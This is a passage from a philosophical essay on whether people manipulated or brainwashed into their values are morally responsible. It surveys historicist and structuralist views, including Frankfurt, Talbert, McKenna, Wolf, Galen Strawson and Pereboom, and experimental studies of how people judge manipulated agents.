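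Their Guarding Principle does better, and it excuses those who did everything others could reasonably expect of them to avoid manipulation, but whose act still resulted directly from it. This covers Beth, who could not reasonably have guarded against a dean who hires brainwashers, but not the clothing company, which could have written fair wages into its constitution before the owners sold their shares.

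Fischer and Ravizza ask whether a person's view of himself rests on his evidence. Evidence matters differently to the Guarding Principle, because what we can expect of people depends partly on what they know about the risk of manipulation and their own weak points. They can know about these without knowing whether they have already been manipulated. If Owen had read that debt-collection firms were sending technicians to the homes of housing clerks, and had still gone to bed with his front door unlocked, he would have less of an excuse for how he treated Mrs Doyle, even if he had no idea that a technician had been to see him.

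## Can someone be blameworthy for acting on values that another person implanted?

Historicists agree that some pasts excuse a person, but disagree about which ones. Structuralists think that whether someone is to blame does not depend on her past. When Sally wakes up with Chuck's values, decides that killing George is a good idea and kills him, a structuralist will say that she is to blame. The psychologists are also to blame, and they have wronged both Sally and George, but on this view that does not excuse her.

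### Frankfurt on wanting one's own desires

Frankfurt's version of structuralism starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. In 1971 he imagined a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients better, though he may be determined never to take it. Frankfurt reserved the term "second-order volition" for a stronger wish, which is for a particular desire to be the one that moves us to act. In later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) connected this with people's ability to observe their own minds as if from a distance and to approve or disapprove of what they find.

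Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts both have second-order volitions, but only the willing addict acts on the desire he wants to act on. Scanlon explains that the willing addict still lacks free will in Frankfurt's sense, because the match between his will and the will he wants is only a coincidence. He would take the drug even if he changed his mind. Frankfurt still held him responsible, because someone whose will is what he wants it to be "cannot claim that his will was forced upon him" (quoted in course notes from Pomona College).

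Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, observes that neither addict controls what he does, but they differ in how far their actions express who they are. A theory that bases responsibility on control would have to treat them alike, which Frankfurt did not do. Sally cannot get rid of Chuck's values, but the willing addict cannot get rid of his craving either, and he is responsible because he is glad to have it.

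Don Locke objected in 1975 that a devil or a neurologist could make people identify with their own desires in the way Frankfurt required. In *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, McKenna (2012) quotes Frankfurt's reply that the causes of a person's identifications are irrelevant to whether he acts freely and is responsible. In 2002, Frankfurt told Fischer that if a manipulator gave someone a new character, that person would be responsible for the actions it led to, since "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts".

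He did add that the person's desires must fit reasonably well with the rest of his psychology, or they are only "disruptive intruders". This condition would excuse Nora, whose insult clashed with everything she thought of Paul. It might excuse Owen on the first morning, if his contempt for debtors clashed with the values the technician had left alone. But it would not excuse Sally, because the psychologists erased whatever conflicted with Chuck's values. So a victim may lose this excuse if the manipulator also erases the values that conflict with the implanted ones.

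This seems strange if we think of an excuse as compensation for what the victim has suffered, but Frankfurt could deny that excuses are compensation. Sally's psychologists did something much worse to her than the hypnotist did to Nora, partly because they turned her into someone who really does want to kill.

### Does somebody have to approve of the approval?

Frankfurt said in 1971 that a decisive commitment to a desire "resounds" through all the higher orders. Watson objected in 1975 that stopping there is arbitrary, because we can ask where the willing addict's approval gets its authority, and ask the same about any desire above it. The philosopher Adrian Piper agrees. We cannot close a question just by deciding that it is closed, and being too tired to ask it does not give our last desire any authority.

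Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, describes two later answers, one of which compares identification with arithmetic. Someone who has added up a column of figures could keep checking the total, but stopping is not arbitrary if his results agree and he has no reason to expect a different one. Similarly, a person can decide to stand by a desire when he finds no conflict about it and expects none.

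By 1992 Frankfurt thought this was not enough to stop the regress, and instead explained identification as satisfaction. A person is satisfied when nothing in him inclines him to change his condition. Satisfaction is not a further desire or decision, so it does not need another desire or decision to support it.

This seems to stop the regress, but it doesn't help much with manipulation. If someone has tampered with the calculator, every check will give the same wrong total, and the user won't expect a different one. Sally likewise finds no conflict when she checks her desire to kill George, because the psychologists removed the conflict.

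Frankfurt could reply that a sum has a right answer whatever the calculator shows, whereas he was asking only what Sally really wants, which may depend only on how her desires now fit together. A historicist thinks it also depends on how she came to have them. So both could agree that Sally is satisfied with her desires and still disagree about whether that satisfaction makes her responsible for the killing.

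Historicists face a regress of their own. Talbert points out that Chuck chose to become wholeheartedly cruel because such a life already appealed to him, and he did not choose to find it appealing. If Chuck has to be responsible for becoming cruel, it is not obvious why he need not also be responsible for having wanted to.

### Beth as Manson's twin

Talbert agrees with Frankfurt's conclusion, but he thinks that talk of higher and lower desires invites the question of where the higher ones get their authority. He looks instead at what a person counts as a reason. In one of Mele's cases, brainwashers give Beth the values of Charles Manson, the cult leader whose followers committed a series of murders in 1969, rather than those of her hard-working colleague Ann. Suppose that this Beth calmly burns her neighbour's hand because it amuses her. We can apply Talbert's argument to her as follows:

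1. Blame is a response to the ill will or disregard that a person's act expresses.
2. A person shows ill will or disregard in how she weighs other people's interests against her own desires.
3. Beth can see that her neighbour is in pain, and she judges that this is no reason to stop.
4. She acts on this judgement in the way people normally act on their judgements.
5. So her act expresses contempt for her neighbour, and it is fitting for him to resent her.

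None of these steps mentions the brainwashers. They explain why Beth judges as she does, but she makes the judgement whatever the explanation is.

Talbert accepts that some manipulated people have an excuse. In the film *The Manchurian Candidate*, brainwashed soldiers do things in which their own desires and values play no part. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a state, which Talbert calls an urge, that made him turn on every radio he saw, although he had no interest in music or news and did not mind silence. If an overwhelming urge makes someone act, we learn nothing about what he counts as a reason, and he may well not be to blame. But he would have the same excuse if the urge had arisen without manipulation.

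Talbert also doubts that implanting a single desire would make a decent person commit a crime she would otherwise have avoided, because she would see no reason to act on it. To make her commit the crime willingly, the manipulators would have to change what she counts as a reason, and that would give her the kind of attitude that blame is a response to.

The first premise is the most open to doubt. Talbert takes it from Strawson but admits that Strawson might not have blamed Beth, since Strawson thought we should stop resenting someone whose mind "has been systematically perverted". The third step is also open to question. If Manson's values have left Beth unable to understand that other people's pain matters, then Wolf would excuse her as she excuses JoJo. A structuralist can accept this, because the excuse depends on what Beth is like now. But then Manson would have the same excuse, and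 Mele's example assumes that he is responsible.

Talbert then considers the victim's perspective. Suppose Beth has Ann's values after all, and her new ambition leads her to injure Ann on purpose to hold up Ann's research. Talbert thinks that if Ann may not blame Beth, she has to treat the injury like an accident or a mauling by a wild animal, which would ignore the fact that Beth hurt her deliberately and out of contempt.

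He also asks us to imagine that ten years have passed since the brainwashing. It is hard to believe that Beth has done nothing since then for which she deserves praise or blame. But if she was not responsible on the first morning, something must have changed to make her responsible. She already had an adult's understanding then and was content with her values. If she has since reconsidered them, she did so using the values the brainwashers gave her.

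This is a good argument against the view that Beth's excuse lasts forever. It is weaker against Cyr's view that she becomes more responsible as she gets chances to reconsider. Over ten years she will have seen how people react to her and perhaps lost some friends, and the brainwashers did not arrange any of that. She may judge this evidence by her implanted values, but ordinary people also have to judge new evidence by the values they already have.

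### Is she still Beth?

If the brainwashers changed enough, we may wonder whether the woman who wakes up is still Beth. Talbert thinks this matters for some questions, such as whether she should repay money Beth borrowed last week. But if she steals something today, we only need to decide how to respond to the person who stole it, whoever she is. The values that guided the theft are hers in any case, since she is the one acting on them.

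One might also argue that the states of mind the brainwashers implanted are not really values, perhaps because a value must have the right history. Talbert takes this suggestion seriously but points out that historicists do not claim this. They accept that Beth has values but deny that those values are hers in the way that blame requires.

It would not help historicists much if the old Beth no longer existed. The new woman would never have had any other character, so nobody could have taken one from her. She would be more like Suzie, whom the god created as an adult, and Mele's condition would not apply to her. We can say that she deserves leniency because of what the brainwashers did to her only if we assume that she is the person they brainwashed, as McKenna does throughout his discussion.

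### McKenna's defence

McKenna argues only that historicists have not refuted structuralism, not that it is true. He sets aside cases like the drunk driver's and considers only direct responsibility. He therefore changes Mele's story so that Beth cannot shed her new values but can still act against them. He thinks most people are like this. He cannot simply stop caring about his wife's welfare, for instance, but such values rarely prevent a person from acting otherwise.

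McKenna then imagines four women who have the same values and face the same choice. Each can go to her sister's wedding or spend the weekend working on an article, and each chooses the article.

- Ann developed her values herself.
- Suzie Normal grew up as Ann did, but from an embryo that a god created.
- Suzie Instant came into existence as an adult.
- Beth got her values from the brainwashers.

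If Ann is responsible, Suzie Normal seems to be too. McKenna thinks it would be arbitrary to treat Suzie Instant differently just because the causes that produced her took a moment instead of thirty years. If Suzie Instant is responsible, perhaps Beth is too, since the two are psychologically alike when they choose.

Mele can resist the last step, because Beth has a bad history while Suzie Instant has none. McKenna replies by asking why a bad history should matter. He describes another version of Ann, who simply absorbed the values of her parents, both obsessive professors. She had not made her own character, so McKenna suggests that if brainwashers replaced her values, she would lose only the opportunity to make one. But Suzie Instant never had that opportunity, so if its loss excuses Beth, Suzie should be excused too.

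A historicist could say that losing an opportunity is worse than never having had it. That seems right as a complaint against the brainwashers, but it is less clear why it should affect what we can blame Beth for.

McKenna also offers four explanations of why Beth might seem innocent even if she isn't. One is that Ann is responsible for more than Beth is, since Ann is also responsible for becoming who she is. Another, which he takes from Arpaly, is that we may fear overlooking the wrong done to Beth. A third is that we may not be imagining Beth vividly enough. If she insulted your child or cheated you out of your savings, and understood what she was doing as well as anyone, you might not find resentment out of place, even if you knew her history.

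McKenna's last explanation is that someone can be blameworthy even when there are good reasons not to blame her. A child who lies because bullies have terrified him may deserve some blame, but he needs our concern more. Mele sometimes asks readers to imagine the sweetest person they know, such as their grandmother, in Beth's place. McKenna replies that we often have reasons not to blame our grandmothers even when they deserve it.

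McKenna uses the same idea to answer a difficult case in which someone reverses the brainwashing just after Beth acts. Blaming the restored Beth seems wrong. McKenna says that she was still blameworthy when she acted, but that blaming her afterward would be pointless, as it would be if she had fallen into a coma. If she had kept the new values, blaming her would have been fitting.

But suppose an accident made Chuck gentle the day after he killed Don. Few people would think it pointless to blame him, and we would still expect him to answer for Don's death, although we would not expect the restored Beth to answer for what she did. A structuralist could say that Chuck has more to answer for because he made himself cruel, but we would want him to answer for the killing as well. So the contrast gives some support to historicism, even if it does not show that Beth was blameless when she acted.

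McKenna remains undecided. He suspects that people may have two conceptions of responsibility, one based only on what a person is like and the other based also on her part in becoming that way. The first seems to him more elegant, but also shallower and "less worth wanting", though he says he cannot explain why.

### Is the ill will hers, and is it fair to resent her?

Historicists can object that the ill will Beth expresses is not really hers. Mele wrote of the original Beth that "external governors lurk" behind her apparent self-government. Talbert replies that nobody else is directing her actions, since the brainwashers have finished and she now decides what to do by her own judgement. Historicists can correctly say that she had no part in forming that judgement, but the two sides disagree about whether this matters to blame.

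They can also object that it is unfair to burden her with blame when she had no chance to avoid becoming cruel. Talbert replies, following the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi, that resentment is a response to whatever makes a wrong important between people, and Beth's history does not change what her act meant to her neighbour. On this view, resenting her is no more unfair than believing that she despises him. This answer seems incomplete, because people who resent someone usually expect something from her, such as an apology, and that can be a burden even if their beliefs about her are true.

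The distinction between attributability and accountability removes part of the disagreement. A historicist can agree with Talbert that burning the neighbour's hand shows that Beth is now cruel, and so that the act is attributable to her, but deny that she is accountable for it. Levy took much the same view of Robert Harris. Some historicists would not concede even attributability. Mele, for example, denies that implanted values of this sort are authentically the victim's own.

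Talbert thinks this compromise is unstable. He says that if Ann may not hold Beth accountable, it is not clear that we still think Beth has wronged her. This seems mistaken. We can believe that Harris terribly wronged the people he killed and still be unsure how far we may condemn him, given what other people had done to him. Similarly, Ann could accept that Beth injured her out of contempt, but not hold her accountable because of what the dean did to Beth.

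Philosophers still disagree about how other people may treat Beth. Strawson thought that when we resent someone, we still see him as a member of the moral community who has failed to meet its demands. This gives us a reason not to excuse Beth from every demand, because we would then be treating her as someone to manage. It seems reasonable for her neighbour to be angry, to tell her why and to expect her to pay for his treatment. It is harder to accept that she deserves to suffer for what she did, as many people think Chuck does. Structuralism is more convincing about resentment than about punishment, and the unfairness of Beth's position matters more as the response becomes harsher.

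### What her ignorance could change

In Mele's original case, Beth does not know about the brainwashers and supposes that she has simply grown tired of her old life. For a structuralist, this mistake excuses her only if it affects what her act expresses or which reasons she can respond to.

When the Beth with Manson's values burns her neighbour's hand, she knows that he is in pain and that she is causing it for fun. Her mistake doesn't affect what the act expresses, just as Owen's didn't when he refused Mrs Doyle.

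If the brainwashers had instead given her a false memory of the neighbour torturing her sister, she might burn his hand in revenge. That would still be wrong, but it would not show that she thinks innocent people's pain is unimportant. McKenna makes a related point about Suzie Instant, who falsely remembers that her father bought her a pony when she was 12. Following Haji and Cuypers, he says that her false beliefs need not excuse her if her action is not based on them. The pony is irrelevant to whether she should miss her sister's wedding, but a false memory of her sister asking her to stay away might excuse her.

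Beth may also have lacked a reason that would have stopped her, because she did not know how her values were formed. We might blame her a little less for this, as we might Owen on the first morning. But she could hear her neighbour screaming. If learning about her own past would have stopped her when his screams did not, this hardly shows that she cared about him.

Suppose she finds out about the brainwashing the next day. If she is horrified by her new values but an overpowering urge still makes her hurt people, she is now like the unwilling addict, and Frankfurt would excuse what she does from then on. He would not excuse what she did the day before, when she wholeheartedly endorsed it. If she instead doesn't care and goes to look for her neighbour again, on Talbert's view she is to blame for the same reason as before.

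## If implanted values excuse, does an ordinary upbringing excuse too?

Nobody chooses who brings them up, and small children can do little to resist the people raising them. If Sally has an excuse because psychologists gave her new values, we may wonder why we don't excuse everyone whose parents gave them theirs. Some philosophers approach this question by considering people who had terrible childhoods. Others start with a victim of manipulation and make his story more ordinary one step at a time, to see whether he ever loses his excuse.

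### Pity for Robert Harris

In 1978 Robert Harris and his brother kidnapped two 16-year-old boys, John Mayeski and Michael Baker, because they wanted the boys' car for a bank robbery. Harris shot both boys. According to an article in the Los Angeles Times (1992), he had also once beaten a man to death, and had served only two and a half years in prison. California executed Harris in April 1992.

Watson told Harris's story in a 1987 essay, *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil*. In it, Harris's sister recalls that their mother pushed or kicked him away when he wanted affection. Many readers come to pity Harris while remaining just as horrified by the murders.

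Wallace (2019), in *Responsibility and the Limits of Good and Evil*, describes the problem this creates for P. F. Strawson, who explained responsibility through feelings such as resentment. Everyone's actions have a history that explains them, so if learning about Harris's past can unsettle our blame of him, learning about anybody's past might do the same. We may also suspect that we would have become just as bad with his childhood, and so feel in no position to condemn him.

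This suspicion is a good reason for humility, but it does not show that Harris had an excuse. A juror may think he would have stolen too if he had been as poor as the defendant. That might make him gentler, but he can still think the defendant is guilty. We can also pity Harris because his mother kicked him as a boy and still blame him for shooting two teenagers.

Watson also raises a harder problem for Strawson. He suggested that blaming someone partly means addressing a demand to him, which seems pointless if he is beyond caring. In that case Strawson would have to exempt the worst people from blame because they are so bad. A defender of Strawson could distinguish people who cannot understand a moral complaint from people who understand it and don't care. It is unclear which group Harris belongs to. The newspaper article mentioned violent young people who had been abused so severely that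 their nervous systems were damaged. If something similar had left Harris unable to understand what he was doing to others, he might have an excuse, but so would someone with the same damage from a car crash.

Harris presumably knew that his parents had mistreated him, though he may not have known how this had made him cruel. Any such ignorance does not seem to affect our reaction, since we would pity him just as much if he could have explained in detail how he became a murderer.

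### Why Wolf excuses JoJo

In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, Wolf (1987) describes JoJo, a dictator's son who was given a special education and accompanied his father on his daily business. JoJo took his father as a role model, and now sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. When he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, he firmly answers yes. Wolf accepts that JoJo's acts come from his deepest self but denies that this makes him responsible for them.

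We might think that JoJo is excused because he did not create his deepest self. But nobody else created theirs either, so Wolf looks for a requirement that people can meet. As Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, explain, she thinks a responsible person must meet three conditions:

- he can govern his actions by his desires
- he can govern his desires by his deepest self
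- his deepest self is sane

Wolf bases her idea of sanity on a legal test and takes it to include the ability to know right from wrong. JoJo lacks this ability, and his childhood matters only because it caused the lack. He would have the same excuse if a fever had left him just as unable to see that torture is wrong, and no excuse if he had come out of the same childhood able to see it. So an ordinary upbringing does not excuse people just because they could not help having it. Most of us were lucky enough to acquire values that let us recognise what we owe to others.

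Wolf extends her diagnosis to Nazis, slaveholders and male chauvinists, who she thinks were not fully responsible if their societies gave them mistaken values that they could not help having. Ray might say this about his contempt for weakness, but he would have to show that he couldn't see what was wrong with humiliating a grieving boy. Showing that everyone on his first building site did the same would not be enough.

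Faraci and Shoemaker object that JoJo may simply not know that torture is wrong, rather than being unable to know it. When they told students his story, the students found it hard to believe that he couldn't see what was wrong with torture. They needed a lot of coaching before they would excuse him, and did so only after imagining that he had grown up on an island with no contact with the outside world.

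Faraci and Shoemaker gave three groups of 30 students different versions of JoJo's story. The students rated how blameworthy he was from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). In a version that left out his childhood, his average rating was 5.8. In a version close to Wolf's, in which he grew up cut off from the outside world, it was 4.77. In the last version, he also spent a year in a developed country when he was 21 and learned that other leaders treat their subjects with respect. The average was 4.93, not significantly different from 4.77.

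These results suggest that a bad upbringing reduces blame without removing it. Faraci and Shoemaker had expected the year abroad to matter, because it gave JoJo a chance to learn better. Wolf could say that the year made no difference because the students thought JoJo was incapable of learning. Faraci and Shoemaker suggest instead that the students may have thought a year was too short to overcome such deep ignorance, but still thought he should have known better. They also admit that, with only 30 students in each group, they may have missed a real difference.

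The experiment did not test whether JoJo's knowledge of his past matters. In both versions that mention his childhood, he presumably knows he learned his values from his father. The students blamed him more when the story left out his childhood, but then only the students did not know where his values came from.

### Galen Strawson's regress

Galen Strawson, in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that no history could make us responsible in the fullest sense, however good it was. He is P. F. Strawson's son, and disagrees with him about this. We can set out his argument as follows:

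1. What a person does, in the situation he is in, depends on the way he is.
2. So to be truly responsible for what he does, he must be truly responsible for the way he is, at least in certain mental respects.
3. To be truly responsible for the way he is, he must have knowingly chosen to be that way.
4. To make that choice, he must already have had some values or preferences to choose by.
5. To be truly responsible for the choice, he must also have been truly responsible for those values, and so must have chosen them by still earlier ones.
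6. Nobody can complete an endless series of such choices, so nobody is truly responsible for what he does.

The argument does not assume determinism. Ray did not choose his contempt for weakness, whether his father or a random event in his brain caused it. Strawson is also discussing a very demanding kind of responsibility. He explains that if people had it, it would at least make sense to say that some of them could justly suffer eternal torment in hell for what they had done. Someone might deny that anyone has this kind of responsibility and still think that Ray owes the apprentice an apology.

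The premise most open to doubt is that we are responsible for our acts only if we are responsible for the way we are. Talbert raised much the same regress about Chuck but drew the opposite conclusion, that we should stop requiring people to be responsible for all the values behind their choices.

Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, points out that our everyday ideas both support this requirement and contradict it. We tend to think people are not to blame for what they could not control, but we also blame a spiteful man for a spiteful remark without asking whether he could have controlled becoming spiteful. Hartman's point seems right, so Strawson cannot simply appeal to common sense. He could say that our everyday blame is a mistake, but he would need an argument that did not already assume his premise.

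Ignorance of origins plays almost no role in Strawson's argument, as in Hospers's. Someone with a complete and accurate record of how he was formed fails Strawson's test, just as someone whose father secretly shaped him does.

### Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom, another sceptic about this kind of responsibility, argues from a series of cases. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, sets them out. In all four, Professor Plum decides to murder Ms White for selfish reasons, and does so. He also has everything that the leading compatibilist theories require. He acts from his own character without constraint, and he wants to have the motives that move him. He responds to reasons, and he can understand moral reasons and control his behaviour by them. The cases differ in what makes his decision inevitable:

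1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he begins to deliberate, they press a button that makes him reason more selfishly. He would not have killed White if they hadn't pressed it.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they do not interfere with him afterwards.
3. Plum's family and community trained him so rigorously that he reasons selfishly much of the time.
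4. Plum is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything that happens.

Pereboom expects us to excuse Plum when the neuroscientists press the button. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could explain why we should excuse Plum in one but not the other, so we must excuse the ordinary Plum too. Pereboom thinks the best explanation of why Plum isn't responsible in any of the cases is that causes beyond Plum's control determined his decision.

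Ray resembles the Plum whose family trained him, at least if Ray's father really did train the softness out of him. But if Pereboom is right and determinism is true, Ray would have the same excuse even if his father had been gentle.

How much Plum doesn't know varies from case to case. In the button case, he presumably doesn't know about the neuroscientists' button, and the programmed Plum may not know that anyone designed him. But the Plum whose community trained him probably remembers much of the training, and the ordinary Plum is ignorant only of remote causes, as everyone is. So if we excused Plum in the button case only because he didn't know about the button, there would be a relevant difference between that case and the training case, and Pereboom's argument would fail.

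Pereboom can reply that his argument does not depend on Plum's ignorance. Suppose the neuroscientists send Plum a message about the button while he is deliberating, having calculated that he will read it and still kill White. People who excused him before would probably still do so, though perhaps less confidently because he was warned.

### Ernie and his twin

One might complain that pressing a button is nothing like having a childhood. Mele's story about Ernie avoids this problem, because he has a normal childhood after the goddess Diana designs him as a zygote. De Marco and Cyr compare him with Bernie, who is exactly like him except that his zygote came about in the usual way. The argument has two premises:

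1. Ernie is not responsible for what he does, because of how Diana produced his zygote in a deterministic world.
2. There is no relevant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way anyone else's does in such a world.

If both are true, nobody in a deterministic world is responsible for anything. Mele presents this argument without endorsing it.

Ernie never learns about Diana, but it is hard to see how this could excuse him. Bernie does not know what caused his zygote to form as it did either, and the only further fact Ernie does not know is that somebody planned his. Telling him would change as little as the planners' notice would in *Walden Two*, because Diana could allow for the effects of telling him when she designed him.

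Ordinary parents also make plans for their children before they are born. A couple who own a bakery may have a son because they want someone to take over the business. If he grows up to enjoy baking, nobody thinks he deserves less credit for his bread because his parents hoped he would. Diana differs from them mainly in being certain of the outcome. But if Bernie's world is deterministic, his future was just as fixed as Ernie's, even though nobody knew what it would be. So people who excuse Ernie but not Bernie have to explain why someone else's knowledge or plans should matter.

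### Blaming the manipulated Plum

In McKenna's terms, a hard-line reply is to deny that the manipulated person is excused, and a soft-line reply is to find a relevant difference between manipulation and ordinary causes. He defends the hard line against Pereboom by taking the cases in reverse order, starting with the ordinary Plum. Someone undecided about determinism should at least leave open whether this Plum is responsible. If there is no relevant difference between the cases, it must also be open whether Plum is responsible when the neuroscientists press the button.

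Pereboom answers that if it seems clear that Plum is not responsible in the button case, an open-minded person should treat this as new evidence about the ordinary Plum. That is reasonable, but the evidence is not very good. Plum would not have killed White without the button, so we may be excusing him as we excused Nora, because the act was out of character. The ordinary Plum does not have that excuse. Pereboom could say that Plum was already fairly selfish and the button only made him a bit more so. But if the murder fits Plum's usual character that well, it is less clear that he has an excuse.

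The hard line is still difficult to accept, because it implies that Plum is to blame for a murder he would not have committed if a stranger hadn't pressed a button. McKenna can soften this by saying that the neuroscientists are to blame too, and that we should also feel sorry for Plum. He needs to claim only that it isn't obvious that Plum is innocent, but this seems more defensible for the programmed Plum and for Ernie than for the Plum with the button.

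### Looking for a difference

Historicists usually prefer a soft-line reply. They can say that the button bypassed Plum's capacities to assess and control his own motives. The programmed Plum had no such capacities before the neuroscientists created him, and Ernie developed his in the usual way, so historicists can blame at least Ernie. A historicist who also excuses the programmed Plum must find another difference between him and the ordinary Plum.

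Buckareff goes further. He thinks that the Plum with the button acts unfreely and also exercises no intentional agency at all. He draws on an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, in which a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions and decides to produce exactly the movements that would carry them out. The man's body does what he intended, but the neurophysiologist decides whether it does. Philosophers widely agree that such a movement is not the man's intentional action. Buckareff argues that the neuroscientists come between Plum and his decision in the same way, whereas ordinary causes do not.

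However, Peacocke's neurophysiologist acts after the man has formed his intention, while Plum's neuroscientists press the button before he begins to deliberate. Plum then considers his reasons and makes a decision, and it seems strange to say that he did not decide intentionally. Pereboom also thinks that Plum would be just as innocent if the button belonged to a machine that had come into existence by chance. No other agent's intention would then come between Plum and his decision, so Buckareff would need another explanation of his innocence. Buckareff's argument also covers only the button case, and Pereboom could start his series with the programmed Plum instead.

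Other philosophers look for a difference that would also apply to Ernie. Robyn Repko Waller holds that a person deserves less blame or praise for an act if someone else effectively intended him to do it and intervened to bring it about, unless he arranged for this. De Marco and Cyr reply that this covers far too many cases. If a friend tells Carl to eat a Snickers because Carl has been cranky, and Carl does, he meets Waller's conditions as fully as Ernie does. Waller can say that Carl's blame is reduced only slightly, but her principle does not explain why Ernie's should be reduced much more. Applied to upbringing, the principle would also have the odd result that a girl deserves less credit for thanking her hosts if her father taught her to.

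Eric Christian Barnes says a fully free person could easily have acted on an idea that nobody in his community had communicated to him. He counts Diana as a member of Ernie's community because she shaped how Ernie would think and behave. De Marco and Cyr doubt that she communicates anything to Ernie by altering a zygote, which seems a fair objection.

Marcela Herdova argues that Ernie is Diana's tool. She lists several features that help to make one person the tool of another, including:

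- the user covertly ensures, without the other's consent, that he acts in certain ways
- the user has an interest in his acting in these ways
- he would have done something else if the user had wanted him to
- he does not influence the user in return

Herdova's list includes secrecy, but it is not clear that secrecy matters much. If Diana had told Ernie her plan and he had still been unable to depart from it, he would have been her tool in almost every other respect. Herdova does not claim that any one feature on the list is necessary.

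Her last feature points to a real difference between Ernie and someone with an ordinary upbringing. Children change their parents a good deal. A boy who cries when his father shouts at him may teach his father to stop shouting, and a teenager may persuade his mother to change her politics. Few parents can ensure that their child will commit a particular act 30 years later, so an ordinary child is much less of a tool than Ernie.

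Herdova's view faces the same problem that the murder of George's son raised for theories based on what the manipulators intended. Suppose Sally kills a second neighbour because he saw her dispose of George's body, and the psychologists neither intended nor foresaw this. De Marco and Cyr point out that most of Herdova's list does not apply to this second murder, although people who excuse Sally for killing George would probably excuse her for it too.

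### Changing what we mean by blame

Pereboom accepts that Plum is not responsible in any of the four cases, if being responsible means deserving resentment or punishment simply because he knowingly did wrong. He still thinks we can tell Plum that what he did was terrible, ask him to admit it, and try to get him to change and make up for it. If Plum remains dangerous, we can lock him up, much as we might quarantine someone who was not to blame for catching a serious infection. These responses are meant to protect people, improve the wrongdoer and repair relationships, so they do not require him to deserve suffering.

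On this view, an older workman could still take Ray aside and tell him to apologise to the apprentice. It would matter a great deal whether Ray could change his mind, because otherwise there would be little point in arguing with him. Finding out how his father treated him might also help him change, as therapy might, but that would not mean his ignorance had excused him.

Pereboom's proposal has trouble distinguishing Joan, who paid for Chuck's values, from Sally, who woke up with them, because the two are equally dangerous the morning after. He could say that Joan's willingness to make such a deal shows that she needs more reform, but the procedure has already replaced the character that led her to make the deal. If we are sure that Joan deserves something that Sally does not, we have some reason to think that desert does not disappear as easily as Pereboom believes.

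### How people judge manipulated agents

Pereboom's argument begins with a reaction to a case, so it matters what causes such reactions. *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reviews several earlier experiments, including one from 2015 in which Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw asked people about workers who attacked a village. People blamed the workers less if their government had intentionally manipulated them into it than if it had influenced them without meaning to, which suggests that the manipulator's intentions affect how much people blame the person manipulated.

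Sripada's experiment suggests that people excuse manipulated agents because manipulation damages them. Participants thought that a man who killed a woman was less free and less responsible if an evil scientist had manipulated him than if the scientist had planned to but never did. Sripada thinks their judgments depended partly on whether the man seemed to have acted on corrupted information, and partly on whether the killing seemed to reflect the kind of person he really was.

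In 2013 Adam Feltz tested Pereboom's four cases and found that people's ratings of free will, responsibility and blame differed significantly between them. People also thought that a brain tumour reduced responsibility less than a manipulator did. These results do not refute Pereboom's claim that no difference between the cases justifies treating them differently, but they show that he cannot assume that people who excuse the manipulated Plum will also excuse the ordinary one.

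Murray and Lombrozo tested which features of manipulation affect people's judgements. They ran seven online experiments, each with 480 participants in the United States, using six stories with the same structure. In one, Cedric is having breakfast outside a Manhattan bistro when a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The pill makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone, so he jumps up and knocks the table into Cedric, who falls and dies. Each participant read one version of one story, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each character had caused the death, exercised free will, was morally responsible and deserved blame. Murray and Lombrozo averaged these ratings into one score for each character.

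The first experiment compared the pill with a nut that a pigeon dropped by accident. The coffee splashed the businessman, who would rather kill someone than be scalded. His average score was 5.74 with the pigeon and 3.52 with the tourist's pill.

The other experiments added the tourist's features one at a time. The businessman's score did not change significantly with whether a human or an animal had started the chain of events, whether the tourist had dropped the nut on purpose, or whether he had foreseen that the businessman would jump up. The average score fell slightly, from 4.93 to 4.53, when the tourist meant to make the businessman jump up. When the businessman meant to kill Cedric, his score fell from 5.44 to 4.87 if the tourist also wanted Cedric dead.

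Bypassing had the largest of these effects. In both versions of the last experiment, the tourist wanted the businessman to kill Cedric. The businessman's average score was 5.42 when the tourist brought this about with a nut and hot coffee, but 3.63 when the tourist used the drug. The score of a businessman who meant to kill fell below the midpoint of the scale only in the versions with bypassing.

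Murray and Lombrozo also found that some of the smaller effects occurred without influence. In several experiments, participants held the tourist less responsible when the businessman meant to kill Cedric, even though the businessman had not influenced the tourist. People may divide some of the responsibility between two people who want the same thing. But bypassing reduced the businessman's responsibility far more than anything about the businessman reduced the tourist's.

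They conclude that ordinary judgements do not support both premises of an argument like Pereboom's. People clearly excuse a manipulated person only if the manipulator bypasses his reasoning. Determinism does not involve bypassing, so it differs in a relevant way from that kind of manipulation. This is a good point about the button case, but a weaker answer to the story about Ernie. Diana did not bypass anything he already had, so people who excuse him must be responding to something else.

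Participants in the last experiment may instead have excused the drugged businessman because the wish to kill was not really his, as Sripada's work suggests, and not because the tourist bypassed his reasoning. He may have been decent until he drank the drug, while the businessman with the hot coffee would rather kill a man than be scalded, which tells us something dreadful about him. The drug also gave the first businessman a sudden desire rather than a basic value, which makes him more like Nora than like Ray.

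We also cannot tell from the experiment whether the businessman's ignorance matters, because it varies together with bypassing. The man who is afraid of being scalded knows why he wants to jump up, while the drugged man presumably does not know where his wish to kill came from. To separate ignorance from bypassing, researchers could add a version in which the businessman learns about the pill before he jumps up but still wants to kill someone just as much. For upbringing, they could compare a JoJo who remembers learning cruelty from his father with one who has forgotten it. If people blamed both equally, their sympathy would have to come from what JoJo's father did to him or from JoJo's inability to see that cruelty is wrong.

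## How have courts treated hypnosis, brainwashing and indoctrination?

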